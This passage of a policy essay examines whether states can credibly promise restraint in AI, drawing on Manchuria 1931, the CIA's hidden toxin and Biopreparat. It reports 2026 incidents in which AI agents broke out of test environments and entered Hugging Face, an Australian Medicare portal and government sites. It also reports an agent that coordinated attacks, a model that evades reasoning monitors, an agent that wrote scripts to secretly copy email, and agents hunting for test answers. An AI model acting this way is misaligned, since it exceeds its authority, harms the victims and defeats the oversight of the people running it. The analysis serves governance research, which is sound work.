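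| Machine-tool exporters | Some did not | Export licenses with weak penalties | Rarely | Repeated breaches |

A domestic statute was necessary in these cases but not enough, since Toshiba Machine broke the one Japan had. In the successful cases, outsiders also had a way to learn what firms were doing, and the firms had some reason to cooperate.

It is hard to tell how much each condition contributed, because the low stakes for companies may explain the industry's consent, the statutes and the inspections. Chemical companies did not want to sell nerve gas, so the convention required them to accept paperwork and visits but not to give up a business. Companies accept rules that burden them little, and governments can legislate and inspect more easily when companies don't object.

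Conditions are probably strongest when the government controls something the firm needs. Privateers needed a court to sell their captures, and satellite operators need radio frequencies. By contrast, Toshiba Machine got its money from Moscow, and the Japanese government had no further part in the deal once the machines had left.

### How far this carries over to AI

Frontier AI companies would be easier to inspect than chemical companies in one respect, because there are so few of them. The White House Accord had six signatories, while the chemical inspectors deal with plants in more than 80 countries. Having so few companies also gives each one more influence over the terms. An industry association can bring a reluctant member along, but a treaty that left out one leading AI developer would not reassure anyone.

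The companies are so rich that a fine the size of Toshiba Machine's would not deter them, but a bond on the scale of 1812 might. A developer that had to put up a fifth of the cost of a $20 billion data center would have $4 billion at risk. Congress could let foreign victims claim against that money in American courts, as the Spanish consuls could in a similar way, and this remedy would not depend on the president of the day. It would suit limited harm, such as a break-in by a company's AI system, but no bond could cover the loss of a state's independence.

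Whether the companies would consent depends on what the government promises. Few of them plan to sell tools for foreign conquest, so a rule against helping to threaten another state's survival would barely affect their business and might win their support, as the chemical ban did. A limit on how capable their models may become would restrict their main business and weaken the government too. Marcy refused to give up privateers because the United States had few other warships, and a government whose lead in AI rests on private companies has a similar reason to refuse such a limit.

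A rival would find it hard to punish American AI firms the way Washington punished Toshiba. Washington could close the American market to Toshiba, which depended on it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Beijing has little business to take away from them. Washington has more leverage over Chinese developers, at least those that want American customers.

The biggest difference is that a trained model can be copied. An inspector or spy who carries off a copy has the product itself, as with the drug company's microbe, so developers have a better argument for secrecy than chemical companies had. Penalties after the fact would also do less than they did at sea. A prize court could return a ship to its owner, and even Toshiba's machines were only a few objects in known factories, but no court can retrieve a model that someone has copied abroad.

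Controls on AI companies would have to apply before there is a model to copy, as a launch license applies before a launch. The nearest equivalent to a launch pad is the large data center that a developer needs to train a frontier model. A government could refuse to license the data center or cut off its supply of chips. The United States has export controls on chips but does not require a license for such data centers at home.

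## Can a government bind its own armed forces and intelligence agencies?

Soldiers and spies work for the government, so it should find a promise of restraint easier to enforce on them than on private companies. But an agency can still act against orders or without them, which would be an involuntary defection. A government can also secretly order an agency to break the promise and then deny it. A rival may see the same troops or the same computer break-in in either case.

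The remedies differ, however, because stricter discipline makes an agency less likely to escape control but also makes it a better tool for a government that wants to cheat.

### The Kwantung Army

In 1931 Japan's Kwantung Army guarded a Japanese-run railway in Manchuria, in northeastern China. On the night of September 18, some of its officers set off a small explosion on the line near Mukden (now Shenyang), blamed Chinese troops and attacked. They had not told the cabinet in Tokyo about their plan. Within a day the army held Mukden and several other cities.

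On September 19 Japan's vice foreign minister told the American embassy that the cabinet had met and that the army's commander had orders to stop further aggressive operations, according to the State Department's *List of Papers*, which summarizes the diplomatic correspondence. The army took Kirin (Jilin) within days. By September 25 Japan had assured the League of Nations that it wanted a peaceful settlement and that it had withdrawn most of its troops to the railway zone. Meanwhile, American diplomats were forwarding reports from Mukden that the army had occupied three more towns and was preparing to move on Harbin.

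The foreign minister, Kijuro Shidehara, seems to have meant what his diplomats said. But under Japan's constitution the emperor commanded the armed forces, and the army's chief of staff advised him directly. The cabinet had to work through the war minister, a general who could bring it down by resigning. The cabinet also weakened its own position by accepting military actions it had not ordered. When the commander of Japanese forces in Korea sent troops over the border without the emperor's permission, the cabinet agreed the next day to fund them.

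American officials disagreed about what was happening. Nelson Johnson, the minister to China, telegraphed on September 22 that Japan had apparently planned the attack long before and carried it out systematically. He found no sign that minor officials had acted on their own, according to *Japanese Conquest of Manchuria 1931-1932*, a State Department narrative. Secretary of State Henry Stimson hoped that the civilians in Tokyo would regain control, and he opposed sending a commission of inquiry because he feared it would rally Japanese nationalists behind the army.

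Johnson was right that the attack was deliberate, but staff officers in Manchuria planned it. Careful planning by an army is therefore weak evidence that its government ordered an attack.

In November the Japanese army moved north. On November 19 Forbes, the American ambassador in Tokyo, passed on Shidehara's account that the Japanese had offered to leave immediately if the local Chinese general withdrew his forces to Tsitsihar (Qiqihar) and stopped obstructing the railroad. The army took Tsitsihar at about the same time.

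Jinzhou, which Americans then called Chinchow, was the last seat of Chinese government in South Manchuria. On November 24 Shidehara assured Stimson through Forbes that he, the war minister and the chief of staff had agreed not to attack it. Within days, Kwantung Army troops were advancing toward the city. The chief of staff used authority delegated by the emperor to order them back, and they obeyed. So Tokyo could control its army if its generals insisted. But Stimson had told reporters about the assurance. Japanese nationalists were furious that Shidehara had revealed military plans to a foreign government, and the cabinet fell on December 11.

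Japan's next cabinet stopped trying to hold the army back. The previous cabinet's delegate had already told the League on December 10 that the army would have to fight "bandits." Japan cited this reservation later that month to justify operations near Jinzhou, according to State Department records. The new war minister, Sadao Araki, said that a protest by three foreign powers had not changed his ministry's policy, according to the Press Association's *Manchurian Dispute*. The Foreign Office was expected to answer that it saw no difference between Chinese soldiers and bandits, according to the same report.

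Japanese troops occupied Jinzhou in the first days of January 1932, after the Chinese garrison had left, according to telegrams in a later State Department list. On January 7 the State Department (1932) told Tokyo that the last Chinese administration in South Manchuria was gone.

A year later Stimson reminded the Japanese ambassador that the ambassador had once denied that Japan had any territorial ambitions in Manchuria. The ambassador replied that no cabinet offering a compromise there could survive. A foreign observer could have judged the government's intentions correctly in September 1931 and been badly wrong about them by January. Patell and Guest's type shift usually comes from elections or tempting new powers, but here the army's victories in Manchuria caused it.

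### Eleven grams of toxin

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, poisons that living things produce, and ordered the destruction of all stocks not needed for defensive research. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church discovered how the CIA had evaded the order, and it published the testimony in *Intelligence Activities* (1976).

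Since 1952 the CIA had worked with Army biologists at Fort Detrick, Maryland, on poisons and ways to deliver them, including a silent dart pistol. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had access to the project. When Nixon's order came, the branch chief in charge moved some shellfish toxin from Fort Detrick to a CIA storeroom in Washington. Searchers later found about 11 grams there, which a CIA official estimated could kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed. The branch chief explained that the toxin was so costly and difficult to isolate that destroying it made no sense.

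Richard Helms, the CIA director in 1970, testified that he had told his staff to get rid of the poisons. He gave the instruction orally, as he often did. The order should apparently have passed through Sidney Gottlieb, the head of technical services, to the chemist Nathan Gordon, according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. Gordon told the Church Committee that he never received it. Since nobody had put it in writing, the senators couldn't establish who was telling the truth.

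Senator Walter Mondale concluded that the staff had also misled their superiors by waiting to take inventory at Fort Detrick until the toxin had left. In January 1973 a National Security Council committee reported to Nixon that programs to dispose of biological weapons were nearly complete.

The toxin came to light because William Colby, a later director, kept telling his staff to report questionable past activities. In April 1975 an officer from outside the project mentioned the work at Fort Detrick. The CIA found the toxin on May 20 and alerted the White House. In June it told the committee about its investigation. Colby knew of no unauthorized use in the intervening five years.

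The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had come into force only in March 1975, so for most of those years the CIA was disobeying the president without breaching a treaty. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, told the committee that nobody on the American side had asked whether the CIA held such weapons. He expected foreign governments to believe that the president had not been cheating, but to ask for stricter oversight and enforcement clauses in future treaties, although an American assurance had generally been enough before.

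Leonard proposed sending an unclassified written order down to the people who handle the material. Each official would certify that he had understood it and that, as far as he knew, his office was complying. Leonard had heard that the Army did something similar for the treaty limiting missile defenses. Such certificates wouldn't stop a determined liar, but they would show whether an order had arrived. A president who told an agency to delete a dangerous AI model could use the same procedure, though he would have less reason to trust the result. The toxin was hard to replace, so its keepers had to hide the original, whereas someone who wanted to keep a model could copy it and then delete the original in front of witnesses.

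### Biopreparat

Leonard also told the senators that the United States had signed the convention knowing it could not check on other countries. He added that, as it had turned out, the government could not even know what it was doing itself.

The Soviet Union signed the same convention in April 1972. Within about two years its leaders had set up Biopreparat, which claimed to make vaccines and drugs for civilians. Its scientists secretly developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, alongside older military laboratories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director before he emigrated to the United States in 1992, said it had employed more than 30,000 people.

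The Soviet biological weapons program was state policy. The Communist Party's leadership approved it under Leonid Brezhnev, but many of the diplomats who vouched for Soviet compliance knew little about it. In April 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Western scientists argued for years over whether to believe it.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British ambassadors confronted Moscow the following May. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, then sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memo about the program, so Gorbachev knew of it by then at the latest. Alibek claimed that Gorbachev had approved an expansion years earlier. Gorbachev still denied the program when Western leaders raised it that summer.

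Biopreparat's managers told their scientists that the Americans were cheating too, according to Alibek. The CIA's toxin may have made this easier to believe, although the Soviet program began before the toxin became public.

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted the breach in 1992 and ordered an end to the work that April. Western governments could not tell whether his generals obeyed him, because the military never opened its main biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

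The size of a secret operation gives a rival some evidence about who is behind it. A few officers can hide half an ounce of poison from their director, but not tens of thousands of employees from the government that pays them. A secret data center large enough to train a frontier model would likewise almost certainly have the government's approval. But using an existing model to attack a foreign network takes few people, so either the government or a handful of officers could be responsible.

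Better evidence comes from what a government does after it learns of a breach. The CIA's leaders reported the toxin to the White House and Congress. Tokyo kept Manchuria and later promoted the officers who had planned the attack. But a rival that fears that a breach would destroy it can't wait for this evidence.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some on aircraft that allied pilots would fly. Members of a congressional committee who toured the bases that year found that little more than an American sentry with a rifle separated some of these weapons from an allied crew. They worried that a pilot, a disturbed officer or the leaders of a coup might seize one. American weapons engineers designed a coded lock, the permissive action link, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered its use on nuclear weapons in NATO countries.

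The lock blocks part of the weapon's arming process until someone enters the right code. Later models use longer codes and disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The troops who guard or carry the weapon receive the code only with an authorized order to use it. The Navy didn't put such locks on its submarine missiles during the Cold War because it feared that an attack might cut a submarine off from its commanders. It relied instead on procedures that required several crew members to act together.

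Patell and Guest point out that permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, constrain individuals but not the military as a whole. A president who wants to fire the weapons can release the codes. They still take the locks as evidence that states can credibly lock certain weapons.

The illustrative formula for several holders gave a single state project an 11.8 percent chance of a breach. A perfect lock would remove only the risk of unauthorized action, leaving the 10 percent chance that the government itself exploits its lead. If the agency were as undisciplined as the Kwantung Army, with a 10 percent chance of acting on its own, the total without a lock would be 19 percent. That is above the 15 percent at which the rival attacks, and a perfect lock would lower it to 10 percent. Locks are therefore most useful to a government whose rivals trust it more than they trust its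 officers.

A lock would also protect software less well than it protects a bomb, because someone who steals a model's weights can retrain a copy to remove the lock, whereas a bomb thief still has to defeat it.

### Special access programs

A president who can't block his own access can at least accept rules about whom he has to tell. The Defense Department keeps its most sensitive weapons in special access programs, which are open only to people it has specifically approved. It reports on these programs to Congress, but the secretary can "waive" a program, which lets him leave details out of the reports and inform only four people on each of the defense and intelligence committees: the chair, the senior member of the other party, the staff director and a security manager.

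Patell and Guest think weapons developed with powerful AI might end up in such programs, where they would worry rivals most. They suggest barring waived status for these weapons, either as department policy or, more strongly, by statute. The department could also declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. Finally, they suggest giving a role in diplomacy to the under secretary for policy, who helps oversee the programs and could explain them to foreign counterparts.

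They acknowledge that such announcements might backfire. Publishing special rules for AI-derived weapons suggests that a government expects to have them, which could speed up the competition or even raise the risk of a preventive attack.

### Covert action and its exceptions

A covert action is meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role, and the president must approve each one in a written finding.

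| Circumstances | Whom the president must tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary covert action | The House and Senate intelligence committees | Before it begins |
| "Extraordinary circumstances" affecting vital interests | Eight congressional leaders, the "Gang of Eight" | Before it begins; he can renew the limit after 180 days by giving reasons |
| No advance notice | The intelligence committees, with his reasons for the delay | "In a timely fashion" |

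Patell and Guest also mention a 48-hour deadline for telling Congress, but the statute's 48-hour deadline is for the president to put an oral emergency decision in writing.

The law doesn't define "timely." In January 1986 President Reagan approved arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to inform Congress, which learned of them from the press that November. Congress tightened the rules in 1991 but kept the vague wording.

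Patell and Guest would replace it with a fixed period, abolish the renewable limit and extend notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation might amount to a use of force. They also want Congress consulted before any first strike, which they define as a surprise attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The consultation requirement would need careful drafting, because an attack by AI systems might take minutes and involve no troops. A 2014 bill would have required consultation only over combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week.

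The law on covert action has another gap, which matters more as AI does more hacking. It exempts "traditional military activities," and in 2018 Congress placed many secret military cyber operations in that category. The Defense Department must report sensitive ones to the armed services committees, but only afterward, within 48 hours. A president could therefore choose which rules apply by choosing whether spies or soldiers carry out an operation.

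Giving Congress more notice would help most in keeping an agency from escaping control, since staff who expect questions from senators have more reason to obey. It would do less to stop a government from cheating. Patell and Guest hope that oversight would make breaking a promise more politically damaging, but voters can't punish what they never hear about, and the eight leaders may not disclose what they learn. Members might also support the operation. Beijing couldn't tell whether a secret briefing had restrained a president or encouraged him. A foreign government could more easily interpret a public statute requiring Congress's consent to a first strike, and a president who ignored it would at least be breaking the law.

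These rules also depend on agencies knowing and reporting what they have. The Senate learned of the toxin because the CIA found it and reported it.

### How intelligence agencies use frontier models

Intelligence agencies were using large language models well before the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In 2024 the CIA said that thousands of analysts across the American agencies were using Osiris, a chatbot it had built to summarize unclassified material. The same year, Microsoft announced that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for the agencies on a network cut off from the internet. Little is public about what the agencies use these models or Claude for.

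The best-known claim about offensive work is that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects government networks, has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that reports of this appeared in early June 2026, but he doesn't name the outlets. He infers that the work was for future offensive operations. The reported use is plausible, because finding such weaknesses is part of the agency's job, but it remains unconfirmed.

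If the reports are accurate, they also show how hard it is to interpret an agency's conduct from outside. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months earlier and was fighting the company in court. The department's leaders may have made an exception for work they considered essential, or the NSA may have had more freedom than the public orders suggested. A Chinese official relying on those orders would have misunderstood what the department was doing.

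Washington has similar trouble with China. In November 2025 Anthropic said that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, succeeding in a few cases. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Even if the Chinese state did sponsor the hackers, officials may not have chosen the targets. American prosecutors alleged in 2025 that a Chinese contractor, i-Soon, had carried out some break-ins on government instructions and others on its own initiative, then tried to sell what it stole to Chinese security agencies.

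None of the reported uses would by itself break a promise of restraint, since states spy on one another without threatening each other's survival. But access gained by spying on a power grid or a military network can also be used for sabotage. The NSA's directors have usually also led Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, so the same person could order spying or sabotage. A foreign government that found American code in its networks would have to guess what it was for and whether the president knew about it.

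## What happens to a promise when AI systems act without authorization?

In 2026 several AI companies admitted that their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organizations' computers without anyone telling them to. Most of these agents were still in training or testing. A government that finds foreign code in its networks therefore has to consider the possibility that no human intended the break-in.

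An agent's restraint is harder to rely on than an officer's or a company's. The threat of punishment deters officers and executives because they want to keep their freedom and their money. An agent's conduct depends on its training, which can reward the wrong thing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, argues that if the program that scores an agent fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. A government can fine the developer, but the fine helps only if the developer knows how to change the agent's behavior.

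A developer can also run one model as thousands of copies. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that only 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A weakness in one copy of a model is likely to appear in many others.

AI agents may also finish an unauthorized action before anyone notices, whereas Tokyo had time to order the Kwantung Army back when it advanced on Jinzhou in 1931. Agents' misconduct is hard to foresee as well. A government can watch a nationalist officer, but it would have little reason to watch an agent compiling health statistics, and one such agent broke into an Australian government website.

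### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills behind controls that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

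METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network only on July 19, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face already had, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

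Open Forum's *Running amok* reports that until then, Hugging Face had thought the attack was deliberate and came from a frontier AI company, presumably a Chinese one. Hugging Face's chief executive said the agent's sophistication had suggested a frontier company. Hugging Face was right about the type of company but wrong that the attack was deliberate. An AI system's skill in carrying out an action is poor evidence that a person intended the result.

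If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, no American official could have given Beijing a true explanation for about a week, because OpenAI didn't have one. Washington would have sincerely denied involvement, but a guilty government would have issued the same denial.

Later evidence points to an accident. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the models were only trying to solve the evaluation, and that a Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things." According to Fortune, the agents were looking for the test's answers, while METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. So people with good access to the records can still disagree about an agent's motive, although none of them suggests that a government was behind the incident.

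Beijing would also have had to trust an inquiry commissioned by OpenAI, the company under suspicion. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They spent six days in total on its premises. METR did say that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

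### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved some files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
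|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| September 15 | The agency that runs Medicare confirms the weakness and tells Australia's signals intelligence agency | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
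| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

In late July the signals agency published a notice about the Hugging Face intrusion, apparently unaware that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to learn more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

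The Australian government, an American ally, accepted that the breach was unintended. The agent had obtained aggregate statistics, file names and parts of internal program files and settings, but OpenAI had found no evidence that it reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor," according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

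A Chinese official in the same position would have had reasons for suspicion. He would have found an unreleased American model, without the safeguards of the public versions, inside a government health system, and the model's owner, which works for the Pentagon, had said nothing for 83 days. He might have noticed that health statistics are of little use to a spy, which is some evidence of an accident, but program files and settings could help someone plan another break-in.

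Stronger evidence appeared in late September. According to *More rogue AI attacks reported* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI agents had also entered websites of the US Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (SecurityWeek, 2026) describes the contact more mildly, as unexpected interaction. A government is unlikely to send hackers against its own securities regulator, so these cases make it less likely that Washington was directing the agents. But a rival that had discovered the June breach on its own would have waited three months for this evidence.

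### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, Google and Meta have had incidents similar to OpenAI's. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report. On August 5 Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into an outside service after a contractor accidentally gave it internet access.

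According to the law firm Sibenco, the tests at Anthropic and Meta and a second OpenAI incident took place in an environment run by the same testing firm, Irregular. A foreign intelligence service that saw models from three American companies break out within a few months might suspect a coordinated campaign. The shared contractor is a more innocent explanation, but the service would have to know about it. The shared contractor also undermines the assumption, in the formula for several holders, that each company fails independently.

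Another accident happened during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. In late July the institute gave OpenAI and Anthropic agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the institute says it can't yet establish when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Because the state itself ran this test, a foreign victim would have had better grounds for blaming a government.

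### GPT-6.1 Astra and the later cases

In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. OpenAI gave up a product launch, which is some evidence that it will hold back a model it can't control.

A promise to keep a model from the public offers a foreign government less protection than it seems to. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack and the agent that entered the Medicare portal were both internal, so such a promise would not have prevented either incident. OpenAI has also since released a successor to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, according to OpenAI's safety report. But in some tests it was better at evading monitors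 that read a model's written reasoning, which alarmed the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Forlini reports that OpenAI's public list of incidents had reached 19 by mid-October. Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government's website, although it had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. On November 18 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though the agent never ran them.

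In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI and the state may be counting different things, but a foreign government has no way to determine the actual number of incidents.

Real accidents also make a false excuse more plausible. In December American officials suspected hackers linked to China of using an AI tool called ARTEX against FBI and Agriculture Department systems, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. ARTEX is open source, and researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed control panels for it, so its use does little to identify the attackers. Beijing denied the accusation outright, but after this year a government could instead claim that a company's agent had escaped. Putnam warned of this kind of excuse, and the victim would struggle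 to disprove it.

### When a state is responsible

International law's rules on attribution determine when an act counts as the act of a state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in articles it completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding custom.

A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as ministries and armed forces, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Under this rule, Japan would be responsible for the Kwantung Army's acts even if its cabinet had sincerely objected.

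A state also answers for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The United States had financed, trained and supplied the contra rebels, but the court did not attribute their abuses to it because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in question. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, overall control, for organized armed groups, but the International Court of Justice declined to follow it in 2007.

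A state can also make private conduct its own by later acknowledging and adopting it. Iran did so when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, which students had seized in 1979.

Under the separate duty of due diligence, a state answers for its own failure to take reasonable steps against harm from its territory. The classic case is from 1949, when the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged British warships. The court reasoned that Albania must have known about the mines, and that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Japan and the Netherlands think this duty binds states in cyberspace, but Britain said in 2021 that states' practice did not yet support such a rule.

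| Ground of responsibility | What Australia would have to show | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| State organ | An American agency ran the agent | OpenAI, a private company, ran it |
| Instructions or control | Washington directed the operation | No sign of this |
| Adoption | Washington endorsed the break-in as its own | No sign of this |
| Due diligence | Washington knew or should have known of the danger and did too little | Weak in June, stronger for breaches after July |

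Australia would probably fail on every ground but the last. A Pentagon contract does not make a company's research attributable to the United States, just as US funding of the contras did not make their abuses attributable to it. No treaty makes governments responsible for their companies' AI activities, as the Outer Space Treaty does for activities in space. Even if Australia could attribute the breach to the United States, it would have to show that the breach violated an international obligation, and governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without damaging it violates sovereignty.

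Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* similarly argues that an AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that international law arguably requires states to take care when they allow agents on their territory. It identifies a gap because states usually answer for foreseeable harm, but agents can be unpredictable.

Each disclosure narrows the gap. In June, Washington could have said that it had no reason to expect a research agent to break into a health portal. After the Hugging Face incident, it would be harder to call the next break-in unforeseeable. Awkwardly, the duty also gives a government more to answer for if it tests models and reads incident reports, because it then knows more. A government that chose not to look might escape blame, unless a court found that it should have known.

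Scholars disagree more sharply about agents that states run themselves. Jaemin Lee thinks AI may one day become so independent that it would be problematic to hold owners responsible for acts they neither knew about nor controlled. A 2024 reply on Verfassungsblog argues that the existing rules are enough. *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes agents that refuse to breach a named treaty, would reinterpret the 2001 articles so that what a state's agents do is attributed to the state. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* adds that a state may be at fault earlier, if it failed, while developing or buying a system, to ensure that the system would comply with international law.

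The case for holding the state responsible seems stronger, because Lee's position would reward a state for using systems it can't control, and because an official decided to switch the agent on. On this view, Britain would be responsible if a test like its institute's caused serious harm abroad. OpenAI's government would not be responsible for the company's systems, because even a rule that always held owners responsible would make the company responsible.

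Washington may blur this distinction itself. A new American program for private cyber operations does not exclude AI agents, according to an August 2026 article in Just Security. If a company attacked a foreign network on the government's instructions and its AI agents went further than ordered, the United States could not easily deny responsibility. Privateers raised the same problem, and prize courts dealt with it partly by examining each capture. Nobody has proposed a court that would examine a secret cyber operation before the company could profit from it.

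### Can a government promise what developers can't?

Under these rules, the United States could truthfully tell a rival that it was not responsible for a company's runaway agent, but this would not lower the rival's estimate of the danger.

A government can promise restraint on behalf of a private company only if it can make the company comply, and the company can comply only if it controls its systems. That control is now in doubt. AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay in their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and researchers say that better security alone won't prevent such escapes as agents become more capable. Heavy fines or a licensing law would give a company more reason to control its agents, but would not by themselves give it the ability to do so.

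This obstacle is more basic than the one Putnam described. His negotiators were unsure whether a legislature or a trade union would accept a deal, but they could ask. If a president asks a developer what its next model will do, the developer may honestly answer that nobody knows.

How much this matters depends on how often agents escape and how much harm they do. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. Suppose 100 such incidents happened in a year, and each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of crippling something vital in a rival state. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5 percent, which is higher than the total chance of unauthorized harm in the earlier three-company example. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and nobody has a sound basis for estimating the real one. None of the disclosed incidents came close to threatening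 a state's survival.

The argument is therefore decisive against a promise that no American AI system will ever break into a rival's networks, but much weaker against a promise that the government will not use its lead to dominate the rival. An escaped agent doesn't break the second promise, though the rival may think it does. The danger grows if agents become able to disable a power grid or a military network.

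### Found, disclosed and contained

Defenders of the companies can reply that the system worked. The companies found these failures and have published many of them. By early October OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave. It has also blocked live internet access during training and testing, according to Forlini, and agreed to give four outside evaluators, including METR, extensive access to its models.

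A second Australian case is the best evidence for the reply. Kwon said OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours because it now monitors models in training in real time, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Notice of the Medicare breach had taken 83 days. If notice within 48 hours is typical, a government could explain an accident before the victim had drawn its own conclusions.

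Other evidence is less favorable to the companies. The behavior that led to the Hugging Face attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs that its models were breaking out. OpenAI's list also includes only the incidents it has found, and it would find fewer if a model got better at evading monitors.

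Many of the agents did little harm partly because they were looking for test answers or public statistics and had no use for anything more valuable. The companies' own precautions did not contain the damage in every case. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators gives a personal opinion that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. METR has called for independent investigators to have much deeper access, including the ability to rerun the models and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

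Washington could make Beijing a modest promise to report any escaped AI agent within days, though it can't assure Beijing that none will escape. The two governments announced a channel for AI incidents in September. To keep the promise, Washington would first have to hear about escapes from the companies, and no federal law requires them to report such incidents to it.

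## Could AI systems be built to keep a government's promise?

The 2026 incidents happened because developers could not make their agents stay within limits. If developers learned how, agents might keep a promise better than people. The officers who seized Manchuria did so because they wanted it for Japan, and a CIA branch chief kept his toxin because he thought it too valuable to destroy. An AI agent has no career to protect, and a developer can give every copy the same training. Agents could also outlast a change of government, since a new president who replaced every official would still inherit them.

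Some legal scholars therefore want agents that refuse to break the law or a treaty, even when their own government orders it.

### Law-following agents and henchmen

Cullen O'Keefe, now research director at the Institute for Law & AI, has argued since 2022 that agents that aren't committed to following the law make agreements harder to reach. Companies and states act only through their agents, so each side must trust the other's agents to carry out the deal. In his example, two AI developers consider sharing their future profits so that neither has to rush. One might later tell an AI agent to enrich the company's shareholders. The agent could earn money outside the company and send it straight to the shareholders, making it hard for the other developer to claim its share. If the developers expect this, they may never sign the agreement.

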